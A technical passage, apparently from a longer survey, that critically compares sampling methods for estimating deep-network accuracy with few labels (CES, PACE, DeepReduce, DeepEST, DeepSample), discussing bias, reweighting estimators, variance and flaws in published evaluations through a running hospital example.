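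*Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment?* (Ribeiro Junior and Branson, 2025) reports that when the groups differ in size, the bias disappears as the samples grow, provided the criterion is symmetric. The usual criterion is the Mahalanobis distance, which compares the groups' averages while accounting for the spread and correlation of the characteristics.

CES always takes the best of 300 groups, whereas ordinary rerandomization accepts any group that is good enough. *Asymptotic Theory of the Best-Choice Rerandomization using the Mahalanobis Distance* (2023) studies the closest statistical equivalent, in which the researcher draws a fixed number of random divisions and keeps the most balanced one. According to Ribeiro Junior and Branson, this works much like ordinary rerandomization as long as the number of draws doesn't grow too fast with the sample size.

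These results don't automatically apply to CES, which picks the best of 300 in every round rather than once, building on its previous choices. It also matches up to 20 shares for each of many neurons, while the theory covers a limited number of averages. On CIFAR-100, the apparent bias grew between 50 and 800 labels, the opposite of what the theory predicts for a well-behaved criterion.

### Why there is no confidence interval

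The hospital needs to know how far its estimate may be from the truth as well as the estimate itself. For simple random sampling, the labelled results provide the standard error directly. For a sample with unequal chances, the tester also needs the joint inclusion probability π_ij, the chance that inputs i and j end up in the sample together. Tillé and Wilhelm give the variance for a fixed sample size. Applied to accuracy, it is

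variance = (1/(2N²)) × sum over pairs i ≠ j of (π_i × π_j − π_ij) × (h_i/π_i − h_j/π_j)²,

where the sum counts each pair in both orders. A method has a low variance if it rarely selects two inputs with similar results together and often selects two with different results together. To estimate this variance without bias from one sample, the tester needs to know the joint probabilities, and all of them must be above zero. In the six-input example, two of the five easy inputs never occur together, so the condition fails. The random start of 30 inputs gives every pair some chance in larger problems, but nobody has derived the probabilities for CES.

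A tester might use the ordinary standard error anyway. If CES were unbiased with a relative efficiency of 0.5, the interval would be about 40% too wide, which is wasteful but safe. Morgan and Rubin describe the same effect in experiments, where rerandomization reduces the true standard error but raises the conventional estimate of it.

Bias can make a confidence interval unreliable. On CIFAR-100 with 800 labels, an interval of two standard errors extends about 3.3 points either side of the estimate. The estimate was 5.4 points too high on average, so the interval would usually miss the true accuracy.

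### Estimating the probabilities by simulation

The selection step needs no labels, so the hospital can repeat it as often as its computers allow. If it runs the selection 10,000 times and an image appears in 150 of the samples, that image's inclusion probability is about 1.5%. The hospital then labels one sample and divides each image's result by that image's estimated probability.

The random start gives every image a chance of being selected. With 10,000 images, that chance is at least 0.3%, because any image could be among the first 30. In a sample of 100, where the average probability is 1%, no result can count for more than 3.3 times the average. In a sample of 800, the limit is about 27 times, so a few inputs could dominate the estimate. Uneven weights also increase the variance, which might offset some of the gain from CES.

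Estimating these probabilities precisely takes many runs. An image with a probability of 1% appears about 100 times in 10,000 selections, which gives an estimate within about 10% of the true value. At the speeds measured in 2019, 10,000 runs would take 23 hours for LeNet-5 and seven weeks for VGG-19 on a single machine, though a tester could divide them among many machines. Joint probabilities are much harder to estimate, because a typical pair of images appears together only about once in 10,000 samples. Simulation can therefore reduce the bias in a reasonable amount of computing time, but it does not readily provide a confidence interval.

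A quicker check needs only a few hundred runs. The covariance formula works for any quantity, including the network's confidence, which the hospital knows for all its images. If confidence averages 85% in CES samples but 81% in the whole dataset, the selection favours images on which the network is more confident, and the accuracy estimate is probably too high as well. Matching averages would be less conclusive, since confidence can be a poor guide to correctness on new data.

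Comparing the labelled results from the random start with the rest is a weaker check. At 90% accuracy, an estimate from 30 random labels has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, which is too large to reveal a bias of 5 points.

### Matching the distribution with fixed probabilities

A newer method keeps the aim of CES but fixes the inclusion probabilities in advance. Robertson, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal-probability distributional balance and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, build on work by Grafström and Prentius on samples with equal probabilities. They measure the mismatch between sample and population by the energy distance. With X and X′ drawn from the sample, and Z and Z′ from the population, weighted by the inclusion probabilities, it is

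energy distance = 2 × E|X − Z| − E|X − X′| − E|Z − Z′|,

where E denotes an average and the bars denote the distance between two units' auxiliary values. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Unlike the cross-entropy in CES, it compares all the variables jointly, needs no sections and stays finite when the sample misses part of the population.

The algorithm prepares many candidate samples so that, across all of them, each unit appears about as often as its prescribed probability requires. It then pairs the candidates at random and swaps a unit from one with a unit from the other whenever this lowers their combined energy distance. These swaps do not change how often each unit appears overall. The tester then picks one candidate at random.

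The six inputs could be arranged into six candidates of two inputs each, with every input in exactly two candidates. The lone input stays in two of the six candidates however many exchanges take place, so the tester selects it a third of the time and the plain average is unbiased. CES, by contrast, improves a single sample, and nothing compensates for the inputs that are more likely to end up in that sample.

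Robertson and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the variance, and this limit falls as the energy distance falls. The proof assumes that units with identical auxiliary values have identical results after reweighting. Neural networks violate this assumption when a benign and a malignant image produce the same hidden values. The estimator is still unbiased in that case, but the limit no longer holds. For the confidence interval, they approximate the variance from differences between neighbouring sampled units, but this estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased or conservative.

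They tested the method on artificial populations and on the Meuse data, a standard set of soil measurements, but not on the hidden layers of neural networks. With thousands of neuron values per image, distances may not separate similar images from dissimilar ones well, so the hospital might have to reduce the layer to a few variables first. It could also keep the selection simple and correct the estimate with a predictive model, as some active testing methods do.

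## PACE and DeepReduce: choosing a representative subset

Two methods from 2020 share CES's aim of choosing a small sample that resembles the operational dataset, but they use fixed rules instead of random search. Chen and colleagues proposed PACE (Practical ACcuracy Estimation), which groups similar inputs and selects typical members of each group for labelling. *Cost-Effective Testing of a Deep Learning Model through Input Reduction* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepReduce, which adds inputs one by one until the network's outputs have much the same distribution in the sample as in the whole dataset. Both methods always select the same inputs from the same data, and both estimate accuracy simply as the share of selected inputs that the network gets right.

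PACE responds to three complaints about CES: its selection is random, its choices are hard to explain, and its estimates are not precise enough. PACE offers an explanation for most of its choices. For example, a hospital could tell its doctors that one scan represents a hundred similar ones. We don't know whether labellers find such explanations useful, because Chen and colleagues left that test for later. Because PACE's selection is fixed, any error in it recurs every time the tester runs the method.

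### Finding the clusters

PACE describes each input by the values of the last hidden layer, rescaled so that every neuron runs from 0 to 1. It then groups the inputs with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions and doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance. HDBSCAN replaces the ordinary distance between two inputs a and b with

mutual reachability distance = max(core(a), core(b), distance(a, b)),

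where core(a) is the distance from a to its k-th nearest neighbour. Two scans in a crowded region keep their ordinary distance. A scan whose k-th neighbour is 6 units away is at least 6 units from everything, so it drifts away from the crowd. The algorithm links the inputs into a tree, starting with the shortest distances, discards branches with too few members and keeps the groups that hold together over the widest range of distances. In PACE, a cluster needs at least 80 inputs. Inputs that fit nowhere stay unclustered.

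Distances between inputs become less informative when each input has hundreds of values. If HDBSCAN finds three clusters or fewer, or puts more than 80% of the inputs into one cluster, PACE reduces the layer's outputs to two numbers per input with FastICA, an algorithm that finds statistically independent combinations of the neurons.

PACE then gives 80% of the labels to the clusters, in proportion to their size, and 20% to the unclustered inputs. Suppose the hospital has 100 labels and 8,000 of its 10,000 scans fall into clusters. A cluster of 2,000 scans gets 20 labels. A cluster of 80 would get 0.8 of a label, so rounding matters for small clusters.

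### Choosing prototypes

Within each cluster, PACE picks prototypes with MMD-critic, an algorithm for explaining datasets by examples. It measures how far the prototypes P are from the group G by the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD(F, P, G) = sup over f in F of (E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)]), with X drawn from P and Y from G.

Here F is a family of functions that turn an input into a number, and "sup" means the largest value any of them can reach. If no function in F has a noticeably different average on the prototypes than on the group, the prototypes represent the group well. In practice, F comes from a kernel k(x, y), a measure of how similar two inputs are, and the square of the discrepancy is then

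MMD² = average k within P − 2 × average k between P and G + average k within G.

Suppose a cluster has ten scans, six of one kind and four of another, and k is 1 for two scans of the same kind and 0 otherwise. With a single prototype of the common kind, the squared maximum mean discrepancy is 1 − 1.2 + 0.52 = 0.32. With a single prototype of the rarer kind, it is 0.72. Two prototypes, one of each kind, reduce it to 0.02. Five prototypes, three common and two rare, reduce it to 0 because they match the cluster's proportions exactly.

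The prototypes therefore reproduce the make-up of the cluster when there are enough labels, but with only one label, MMD-critic always picks a scan of the common kind. If the network fails only on the four rarer scans, its estimated accuracy on that cluster is then 100%. Picking a scan at random would also give the wrong accuracy for a single cluster, but those errors would average out over many clusters, whereas MMD-critic favours typical scans in every cluster.

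MMD-critic also returns "criticisms", the members of the cluster least like its prototypes. PACE shows these to the developers to help them understand the cluster, but doesn't count the criticisms in the estimate.

### Inputs that fit no cluster

For the unclustered inputs, PACE uses a form of adaptive random testing with the randomness removed. It starts with the input that HDBSCAN scores as the strongest outlier. After that, it always takes the input farthest from everything it has already picked, the one that attains

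d = max over unselected y of (min over selected x of distance(x, y)).

If four inputs lie at 0, 1, 4 and 10 on a line and the first pick is 10, the next picks are 0 and then 4. The input at 1 comes last because it is so close to the one at 0. This spreads a few labels widely but favours extremes. The picked inputs are therefore varied, but they don't reflect the proportions of the full set.

### The bias from a fixed 20%

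PACE gives the unclustered inputs a fifth of the labels whatever their share of the dataset. Suppose they make up 5% of the hospital's scans and the network is right on 50% of them, compared with 95% of the clustered ones. The true accuracy is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 92.75%,

but PACE's plain average comes to

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 86%,

even if the labelled scans represent both parts perfectly. In general, with q for the unclustered share,

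bias = (0.2 − q) × (accuracy on unclustered − accuracy on clustered).

At q = 40%, the true accuracy would be 77%, but PACE's estimate would still be 86%. More labels would not reduce the error, because the formula doesn't contain n.

Weighting the two observed accuracies by 1 − q and q removes this bias, and it requires no extra labels because the tester knows q as soon as the clustering is done. If the tester also picked inputs at random within both parts, 100 labels would give a standard error of 2.4 points in the example, slightly below the 2.6 of simple random sampling. Without the weights, the root mean squared error would be 7.4 points.

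Chen and colleagues instead tune the split. They tried giving the clusters 50% to 90% of the labels. Overall, 70% and 80% worked best and 50% worked worst, but the best value differed between datasets. The bias formula predicts such differences, because without weights the clusters' share of the labels should match their share of the inputs. Chen and colleagues plan to set the split for each dataset in future.

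Weights would not correct every error, because prototypes may be easier than the average member of their cluster and outliers may be harder than the average unclustered input. The first error raises the accuracy estimate and the second lowers it, so the fixed 20% may sometimes do well by letting them cancel.

### The test on 24 pairs

Chen and colleagues compared PACE with simple random sampling, CES and CSS (stratifying by confidence) on 24 network-dataset pairs. The networks include digit and photograph classifiers, the steering networks from the 2019 experiments and DeepSpeech, which recognises spoken words. In four of the datasets, half the inputs are adversarial examples. Accuracy ranges from 43% to 99%, and the budgets run from 50 to 180 labels in steps of ten.

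PACE's error, averaged over the 24 pairs, ranged from 1.181 to 2.302 percentage points depending on the budget. On average, its error was 51.06% lower than that of random sampling, 50.94% lower than that of CES and 70.12% lower than that of CSS, which could run on only 17 of the pairs. PACE had the smallest error in 295 of the 336 combinations of pair and budget.

These comparisons favour PACE because it was scored differently from the randomised methods. Each randomised method was run 50 times and scored by its root mean squared error (RMSE), while PACE was run once and scored by the absolute error of that run. If errors are normally distributed around zero, the average absolute error is about 20% smaller than the RMSE. A single random sample scored the way PACE was would therefore appear to improve on random sampling by about 20% on average, and it would have the lower error score in 68%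 of cases. Adjusting for this reduces PACE's improvement over random sampling from 51% to roughly 39%.

The results for LeNet-5 on ordinary digits show how misleading one run can be. PACE's error is 0.60 percentage points with 50 labels, falls to 0.07 with 80, then climbs steadily to 0.76 with 180. All 14 published errors are consistent with samples that contain exactly one misclassified input, if rounding added up to three inputs to some of the samples. One failure in 80 inputs gives an estimated failure rate of 1.25%, close to the true rate of 1.32%, while one in 180 gives 0.56%. The estimate with 80 labels was accurate by coincidence, and the next 100 labels made it worse because they included no second failure.

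PACE's error can also rise as more inputs are labelled. For a photograph classifier whose test set was half adversarial examples, its estimate was off by 0.9 points with 50 labels, 7.1 with 110 and 0.7 with 180. Chen and colleagues attribute such swings to imperfect clusters and rounding.

A fairer comparison adds up the squared errors over all 24 pairs, which combines PACE's single runs into something like a mean squared error. Dividing PACE's total by the total for random sampling gives a relative efficiency, shown here next to the published averages.

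| Labels | Average error of random sampling (points) | CES | PACE | Pooled relative efficiency of CES | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.80 | 4.41 | 2.30 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 3.34 | 3.35 | 1.59 | 1.01 | 0.34 |
| 180 | 2.44 | 2.63 | 1.18 | 1.21 | 0.35 |

By this measure, PACE needed about a third as many labels as random sampling, so it keeps its advantage despite the mismatch. But each figure for PACE is based on 24 errors and depends mostly on the large ones. At 180 labels, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 even if the errors were independent, and they are not fully independent because several pairs share the same images.

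Tuning may also have made PACE look more accurate than it is. Chen and colleagues compared several label splits, kinds of features and ways of compressing those features, and they recommend compressing to two numbers because that did best in these experiments. When a method gives one error per dataset, the setting with the smallest errors may have done best by chance. A test on new networks, with the settings fixed beforehand, would show whether the recommended setting is really better.

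### Which parts of PACE matter

Chen and colleagues also ran PACE on other descriptions of the inputs. The output probabilities did worst and the first layer second worst. The raw inputs, such as the pixels of an image, did about as well as the last hidden layer. If this result holds up, the hospital could choose its scans before it has access to any network, and use the same labels to test several networks. The result is also a little suspicious, because raw pixels contain no information about what a particular network has learned, so it isn't obvious why they should identify its failures as well as its own internal values do.

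Removing any component made PACE worse. Picking at random within the clusters did more harm than picking at random among the unclustered inputs. But both variants were scored by RMSE over 50 runs, a stricter measure that explains part of their apparent loss. Without clustering, farthest-point selection from the whole dataset beat MMD-critic, even though MMD-critic ran only once and the scoring therefore favoured it.

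PACE took 5.6 minutes on average, and at most 46 minutes, to choose 180 inputs. Clustering takes most of that time and happens only once, so choosing 1,000 inputs for DeepSpeech took only a minute longer than choosing 180.

All of these results concern overall accuracy. Hu and colleagues describe a later study by Zhao and colleagues, which found that existing methods make large errors when estimating accuracy on single classes, especially from small samples. This would matter to the hospital, because a method could estimate overall accuracy well but accuracy on malignant scans poorly.

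### What the same test showed about CES

PACE improved on random sampling and on CES by nearly the same amount because CES hardly beat random sampling. Averaged over all budgets, CES had an error of 3.25 points and random sampling 3.30. If CES had matched the relative efficiency of about 0.5 reported in 2019, its error would have been about 30% lower than that of random sampling.

Neither a lucky baseline nor a faulty reimplementation explains this result. Across the 18 classifiers, random sampling had an average error of 5.0 points at 50 labels and 2.5 at 180, close to the 5.1 and 2.7 that the standard formula predicts. Chen and colleagues also used the released CES code rather than rewriting it.

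The results for individual pairs are more mixed than the average. With 180 labels, CES beat random sampling on 15 of the 24 pairs, including all six steering pairs. It did worse on the other nine, all classifiers, and much worse on some. For a network that reads house numbers from street photographs, CES's error fell only from 5.8 points with 50 labels to 4.7 with 180, while random sampling's fell from 4.6 to 2.0. An error that stops shrinking as labels are added indicates bias, and a constant bias of about 4 points would produce CES's figures.

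In 2019, CES had a relative efficiency of 0.499 on the digit network trained with 8 and 0 swapped. In the later test on the same network, its error was 3.8 points at 50 labels and 3.5 at 180. The formula gives 5.7 and 3.0 for random sampling, so CES was much more accurate at 50 labels but less accurate at 180. Averaged over the budgets, its relative efficiency was about 0.87. Nobody has explained why the two tests differ. The later results do fit the failure counts from CIFAR-100, where the bias also grew with the sample, and they make the choice of cross-entropy scripts in that study a less likely cause.

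### How DeepReduce works

Zhou and colleagues designed DeepReduce for developers who repeatedly test a network while changing it and want an early estimate before running a full test. The tester sets a target for how closely the sample must match the dataset, and DeepReduce adds inputs until the sample meets it. The tester therefore doesn't choose the number of labels directly, which is awkward for a hospital with a fixed budget.

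DeepReduce begins with a small set of inputs that together activate every neuron the whole dataset activates. It finds this set with HGS, a greedy algorithm from software testing that gives priority to neurons that few inputs activate. The aim is to test the complete network, but neuron coverage is a doubtful guide to how well a set does this. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that test suites with higher coverage detected fewer defects.

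In the next phase, DeepReduce matches the sample's output distribution to the dataset's by reducing the KL divergence between them, averaged over the neurons as in CES. It uses the output layer, which has one neuron per class, instead of the last hidden layer. It divides each neuron's outputs into sections with the same number of distinct values, rather than sections of equal width. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a neuron with outputs 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Two sections would hold the values 1 to 4 and 7 to 10, with 5/9 and 4/9 of the inputs.

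The search runs as follows:

1. For each neuron, find the section that the sample under-represents most, the one with the largest ratio of dataset share to sample share.
2. Among the remaining inputs, find those that fall into the most of these sections.
3. If several tie, take the one that leaves the lowest KL.
4. Add it to the sample, and stop once KL is below 0.001.

CES compares 300 random groups per round, whereas DeepReduce looks through every remaining input. This full search is practical because the output layer is small. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, DeepReduce took 14 seconds with the output layer and 24 minutes with the last hidden layer.

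### What DeepReduce achieved

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. DeepReduce kept between 2.5% and 17.9% of each dataset, 7.5% on average. Its estimates were off by 0.62 percentage points on average, compared with 0.85 for random samples of the same size and 2.15 for CES.

DeepReduce's samples contained 250 to 4,239 inputs, and random samples that large are already accurate, so the claim that it saves over 92.5% of the testing cost should be judged against random sampling. DeepReduce lowers the average absolute error from 0.85 with random sampling to 0.62. This comparison is fairer than the one for PACE because both figures are averages of absolute errors. DeepReduce beat the random average on 12 of the 15 networks. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because it was run only once on each network and a single random sample would also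 beat the random average about 58% of the time.

DeepReduce's largest error, 1.8 points on LeNet-1, is probably overstated. LeNet-1's published accuracy is 97.5%, but random samples of nearly half the dataset averaged 98.6% over 50 runs. Measured against the 98.6% average, the error would be 0.8 points.

The same experiments provide more evidence that CES is biased, and they also show the direction of the bias. Over ten runs, CES overstated accuracy on all four CIFAR-100 networks, by 3.3 to 5.7 points, and on all three ImageNet networks, by 1.2 to 2.8 points. The random samples averaged within 0.4 points of the true accuracy on all seven. On CIFAR-10, CES overstated accuracy for three networks and understated it for two.

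When Zhou and colleagues gave DeepReduce sections of equal width, like those of CES, its average error on the CIFAR-10 networks rose from 0.5 points to 6.3. With ten classes, an output neuron is close to zero for about 90% of the inputs, so nearly all inputs fall in one section and the others are almost empty. This supports the suspicion that nearly empty sections distort the selection in CES, although the experiment used the output layer. The other variants changed the error much less. The average was 1.2 points without the coverage phase and 0.8 points when inputs were added at random after that phase. Five networks with one run each are too few to distinguish these values from 0.5.

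The coverage phase has a clearer effect on the number of labels needed. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, this number ranged from 286 to 4,717 depending on the coverage measure, because some measures require thousands of inputs before the matching begins. The largest sample had about sixteen times as many labels as the smallest, and its error was 0.7 points compared with 1.3.

Like PACE, DeepReduce gives every input an inclusion probability of either 0 or 1, so the sample cannot be reweighted and gives no valid standard error. A fixed sample is still useful for comparing versions of a network. Zhou and colleagues modified one CIFAR-10 network in seven ways, such as by adding a layer or changing the learning rate, and reused the labelled inputs chosen for the original. All seven accuracy estimates were 0.85 to 1.31 points too low. Because the errors were so similar, the estimated difference between any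 two versions was within half a point of the true difference.

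## DeepEST and DeepSample: seeking failures and correcting for it

CES, PACE and DeepReduce all aim for a small sample that resembles the whole operational dataset. Guerriero and colleagues objected that such a sample contains few failures when the network is accurate, and in 2021 they introduced DeepEST to seek out failures. In their experiments, a random sample of 200 handwritten digits contained on average fewer than three that LeNet-5 misclassified.

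DeepEST deliberately selects inputs that are likely to fail, then corrects the accuracy estimate for that selection. In 2024 the same researchers added five more methods, which use either the same correction or stratified sampling, and compared them all under the name DeepSample. With most of these methods, a hospital would pay for the same number of labels as before but get both an accuracy estimate and more misread scans to send to the network's vendor.

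### Why reweighting removes the bias

Let y_i be 1 if the network fails on input i and 0 if it is right, so that the average of y over the dataset is the failure rate, 1 − acc. The tester draws n inputs one at a time, and an input may come up twice. If p_i is the chance that a given draw picks input i, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum over the draws of y_i / (N × p_i).

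Each failure is weighted by the inverse of its selection probability, so a failure that was twice as likely to be picked as the average input counts half. A draw picks input i with probability p_i and contributes y_i / (N × p_i), so its expected value is the sum of y_i / N over all inputs, which is the true failure rate. The average of n such draws has the same expected value, so the estimator is unbiased. This requires only that every failing input has some chance of being selected.

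The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, used earlier for balanced sampling, divides by the inclusion probability π_i instead. *Unequal probability sampling*, an online textbook chapter, introduces a variable δ_i that is 1 if input i is in the sample and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate is the sum of δ_i × y_i / (N × π_i) over the whole dataset. δ_i equals π_i on average, so the probabilities cancel again. Under simple random sampling, π_i is n/N for every input and the formula reduces to the plain average.

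The choice between the two depends on which probabilities the tester knows. If each draw depends on the previous ones, π_i is hard to calculate, because the tester would have to consider every order in which the sample could have been drawn. The chance of selection at the current step is easy to calculate, so DeepEST's estimator uses that instead.

### How strongly to favour doubtful inputs

An unbiased estimate can still be far off. The variance of the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is

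variance = (1/n) × [(1/N²) × (sum over the failing inputs of 1/p_i) − (failure rate)²],

so a few failures with very small p_i can make it enormous.

Sampling with unequal probabilities comes from surveys of units that differ in size. Hansen and Hurwitz (1949), in *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling*, recall their earlier finding that selecting units in proportion to size sometimes helps, and give a method for finding the probabilities that minimize the variance at a fixed cost. If a firm with ten times the staff has about ten times the sales, and firms are selected in proportion to staff, then sales divided by the selection probability is about the same for every firm, so almost any sample gives roughly the right total. The corresponding ratio for accuracy can't stay nearly constant in this way, because y_i is either 0 or 1 and can't grow in proportion to p_i.

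Let f_i be the chance that the network fails on input i. On average, the sum in the variance formula is the sum of f_i / p_i. This equals N² times the average f, both when p_i is proportional to f_i and when every p_i is 1/N. Selecting inputs in proportion to their chance of failure finds many more failures than simple random sampling, but the estimate is therefore no more precise. The variance is lowest when p_i is proportional to the square root of f_i.

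The hospital's 10,000 images show the difference. As before, the network fails on 2.5% of the 8,000 high-confidence images and 40% of the 2,000 low-confidence ones. A doubtful image is therefore 16 times as likely to fail, and the square root of 16 is 4. With 100 labels:

| Chance of a doubtful image relative to a confident one | Doubtful images labelled | Failures found | Relative efficiency | Relative efficiency if confidence is useless |
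|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random sampling) | 20 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 50 | 21 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 80 | 33 | 1.00 | 3.50 |

The last column assumes that both groups have the same failure rate of 10%. A moderate preference for doubtful images gives the best estimate and does limited harm if confidence predicts failures poorly. The stronger preference finds 50% more failures, but it loses the whole gain in precision and triples the variance if confidence is useless. The objection to representative samples is therefore partly right, since labelling correct answers wastes some effort even in estimation, though far less than in finding failures.

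### How DeepEST selects inputs

DeepEST needs an auxiliary variable that indicates which inputs are likely to fail. Guerriero and colleagues tried the network's confidence, the surprise scores LSA and DSA, and a combination:

P = confidence × (1 − DSA), with DSA rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

An image with a confidence of 0.9 and a rescaled DSA of 0.4 has P = 0.54. The cut-off is 0.7 for both confidence and P, so the image counts as doubtful by P but not by confidence alone. The cut-off for DSA is the average plus two standard deviations, and for LSA it is the average plus the variance.

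The tester picks the first input at random. For every later one, a random number decides between two kinds of step. With probability r = 0.8 the tester takes a weighted step, which favours inputs past the cut-off, and otherwise picks at random among all the unlabelled inputs. No input comes up twice. If s is the set already labelled and k its size, the chance of picking input i next is

q_i = r × (sum over j in s of w_ij) / (the same sum, added up over all unlabelled inputs) + (1 − r) / (N − k).

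The weight w_ij links a candidate i to a labelled input j and is zero if i is not past the cut-off.

DeepEST's published weights don't make it adaptive in the sense Guerriero and colleagues describe, where the inputs selected so far guide the search towards clusters of failures. In the 2021 definition, the weight w_ij between a candidate i and a labelled input j is the score of j. The sum over the labelled inputs is therefore the same for every candidate past the cut-off, and all of them have an equal chance of selection. The 2024 definition uses the score of i instead, so a candidate's chance is proportional to its own score. In both versions, the labelled inputs cancel out of the formula and affect the next choice only because the tester can't pick them again. The formula doesn't use the labels either. Unless the released code defines the weights differently, a hospital could choose all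 its scans in advance and order the labels in one batch.

### The step-by-step estimate

After each step, the tester makes a fresh estimate of the failure rate from the failures already found and the newly labelled input i:

z = (1/N) × (failures among the inputs labelled earlier + y_i / q_i).

At each step, the tester knows exactly how many failures have been found so far. By the same cancellation as before, y_i / q_i equals, on average, the number of failures among the inputs that were still unlabelled. Adding the two therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the total at every step. The final estimate is the average over all n steps, where the first step counts as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

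Suppose the hospital has labelled 100 of its 10,000 images and found 40 failures. Of the other 9,900 images, 920 are below the confidence cut-off and have equal weights. The chance of picking a particular one of these next is 0.8/920 + 0.2/9,900, or about 1 in 1,124. If that image is a failure, z = (40 + 1,124) / 10,000, or 11.6%; otherwise z is 0.4%.

A confident image can come up only in a random step, with a chance of 0.2/9,900, or 1 in 49,500. A failure there gives z = 495%, which is impossible as a failure rate but correct as a term in the average. With 200 labels, it adds about 2.5 percentage points to the final estimate. No failure can add more than that, because the random steps give every input at least a fifth of the chance it would have under uniform random sampling. However, only about 40 of the 200 steps are random, and these have to represent all the confident images, so the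 estimate for that part of the dataset is only about as precise as one from 40 random labels.

### What DeepEST achieved

Guerriero and colleagues tested DeepEST on five network-dataset pairs with 10,000 images each, choosing 200 images and repeating each selection 30 times. Two of DeepEST's four variants appear here. The relative efficiencies are the inverses of the published precision ratios.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy | Failures found by random sampling | DeepEST, confidence | DeepEST, combination | Relative efficiency, confidence | Relative efficiency, combination |
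|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 99.1% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.23 | 0.13 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 98.7% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.58 | 0.06 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.58 | 0.36 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.24 | 1.97 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.34 | 1.45 |

On the MNIST networks, the confidence variant found nearly half of the failures in the dataset by labelling 2% of the images, an impressive result for engineers who want to repair a network.

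According to the published summary, DeepEST finds 5 to 30 times more failures with the same number of labels, but the individual results vary more than that. The highest ratio is 32, for the confidence variant compared with CES on LeNet-5. On CIFAR-100 the same variant found only 2.3 times as many failures as random sampling, and on ConvNet12 the LSA variant found no more than random sampling did. The ratios vary partly because there is less room for improvement when random sampling already finds many failures. If a random sample of 200 contains 57 failures, no method can find more than about 3.5 times as many with the same number of labels.

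When guided by confidence, DeepEST found the most failures, but its accuracy estimates were less precise than those from random sampling on all five networks. An MSE ratio from only 30 repetitions can easily be off by a factor of two, so the smaller differences are weak evidence individually, but all five favour random sampling. The combined variant was much more precise. On LeNet-5, its relative efficiency of 0.06 would make 200 labels as good as more than 3,000 random ones. On both VGG16 networks, however, it was also less precise than random sampling.

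The confidence of the failures explains much of the pattern. On MNIST, hardly any image with a confidence above 0.7 failed. On CIFAR-100, many failures had high confidence, and only the random steps can reach those. If all failures were like this, DeepEST's mean squared error would be about five times that of random sampling. The measured ratio of 7.24 for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 is somewhat above this limit, but the difference is within the noise of 30 repetitions.

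The variants' relative performance depended on the number of labels. With 50 or 100 labels on CIFAR-100, both CES and random sampling beat the combined variant, while on ConvNet5 the combined variant's advantage in precision was greatest with the fewest labels. With 400 or 800 labels on ConvNet5, the confidence variant found fewer failures than the DSA variant, because it had already found the easy ones and rarely selected the rest, which had high confidence.

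### The five methods of DeepSample

Unlike DeepEST, DeepSample separates the choice of score from the choice of how to use it in selecting inputs. Guerriero and colleagues turn each auxiliary variable into a score that is higher for riskier inputs, such as 1 − confidence. An input's selection probability p_i is its score divided by the total over the dataset. Rounding may turn a very high confidence into exactly 1. The input would then have no chance of selection, and the proof of unbiasedness would not cover a failure on it.

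**SUPS** (simple unequal probability sampling) uses these probabilities most directly. The tester makes n independent draws with probabilities p_i and applies the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. If the confidences were calibrated, 1 − confidence would be the chance of failure, and SUPS would be the natural choice discussed above, which finds many failures but has the same variance as random sampling.

**RHC-S** takes its name from the statisticians Rao, Hartley and Cochran and avoids repeated inputs. The tester randomly divides the dataset into n groups of equal size and draws one input from each, with chances proportional to p_i. With Q the total of the p_i in an input's group,

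estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum over the groups of y_i × Q / p_i.

An input is drawn from its group with probability p_i / Q, so the expected value of each term is the number of failures in that group. The hospital would form 100 groups of 100 images. If the image drawn from a group has 4% of the group's total score and the network misreads it, it counts as 25 failures and adds 0.25 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. Because no input is drawn twice, the variance is that of SUPS multiplied by (N − n)/(N − 1), the same factor as for simple random sampling. This factor is 0.95 even for 800 labels out of 15,000 inputs, so the two methods should perform almost identically.

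**SSRS** (stratified simple random sampling) uses k-means clustering to divide the dataset into ten strata of inputs with similar scores. It selects inputs within each stratum and computes the estimate as in ordinary stratified sampling. It sets the number of labels per stratum with Neyman's formula, but uses the variation in the score because the tester doesn't know how much correctness varies within a stratum.

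That substitution can go wrong. Suppose the hospital had only its two strata, and confidence had a standard deviation of 0.01 among the 8,000 confident images and 0.1 among the 2,000 doubtful ones. The confident images would get 29 of 100 labels, for a relative efficiency of 0.75. If the network failed on the same images but was so sure of its answers that the standard deviation among the confident images was 0.002, they would get only seven labels and the relative efficiency would be 2.6.

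**GBS** (gradient-based sampling) uses the same strata and estimator, but decides after every label where to spend the next one. The tester picks the stratum in which one more label would reduce the variance most, which is the one with the largest value of

P_j² × s_j² / n_j²,

where s_j² now comes from the labels collected so far. This avoids relying on the score's spread, but the hospital has to wait for each result before choosing the next scan. Early luck can also mislead it. If the network is right on 97.5% of the confident images, the first five labels there show no failure 88% of the time. The estimated s_j² is then zero, and a program that applied the rule literally would never return to that stratum. Its estimate would stay at 100%, which overstates the overall accuracy by 2 points. A program therefore has to guarantee every stratum some minimum number of labels or keep its estimated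 variance above zero.

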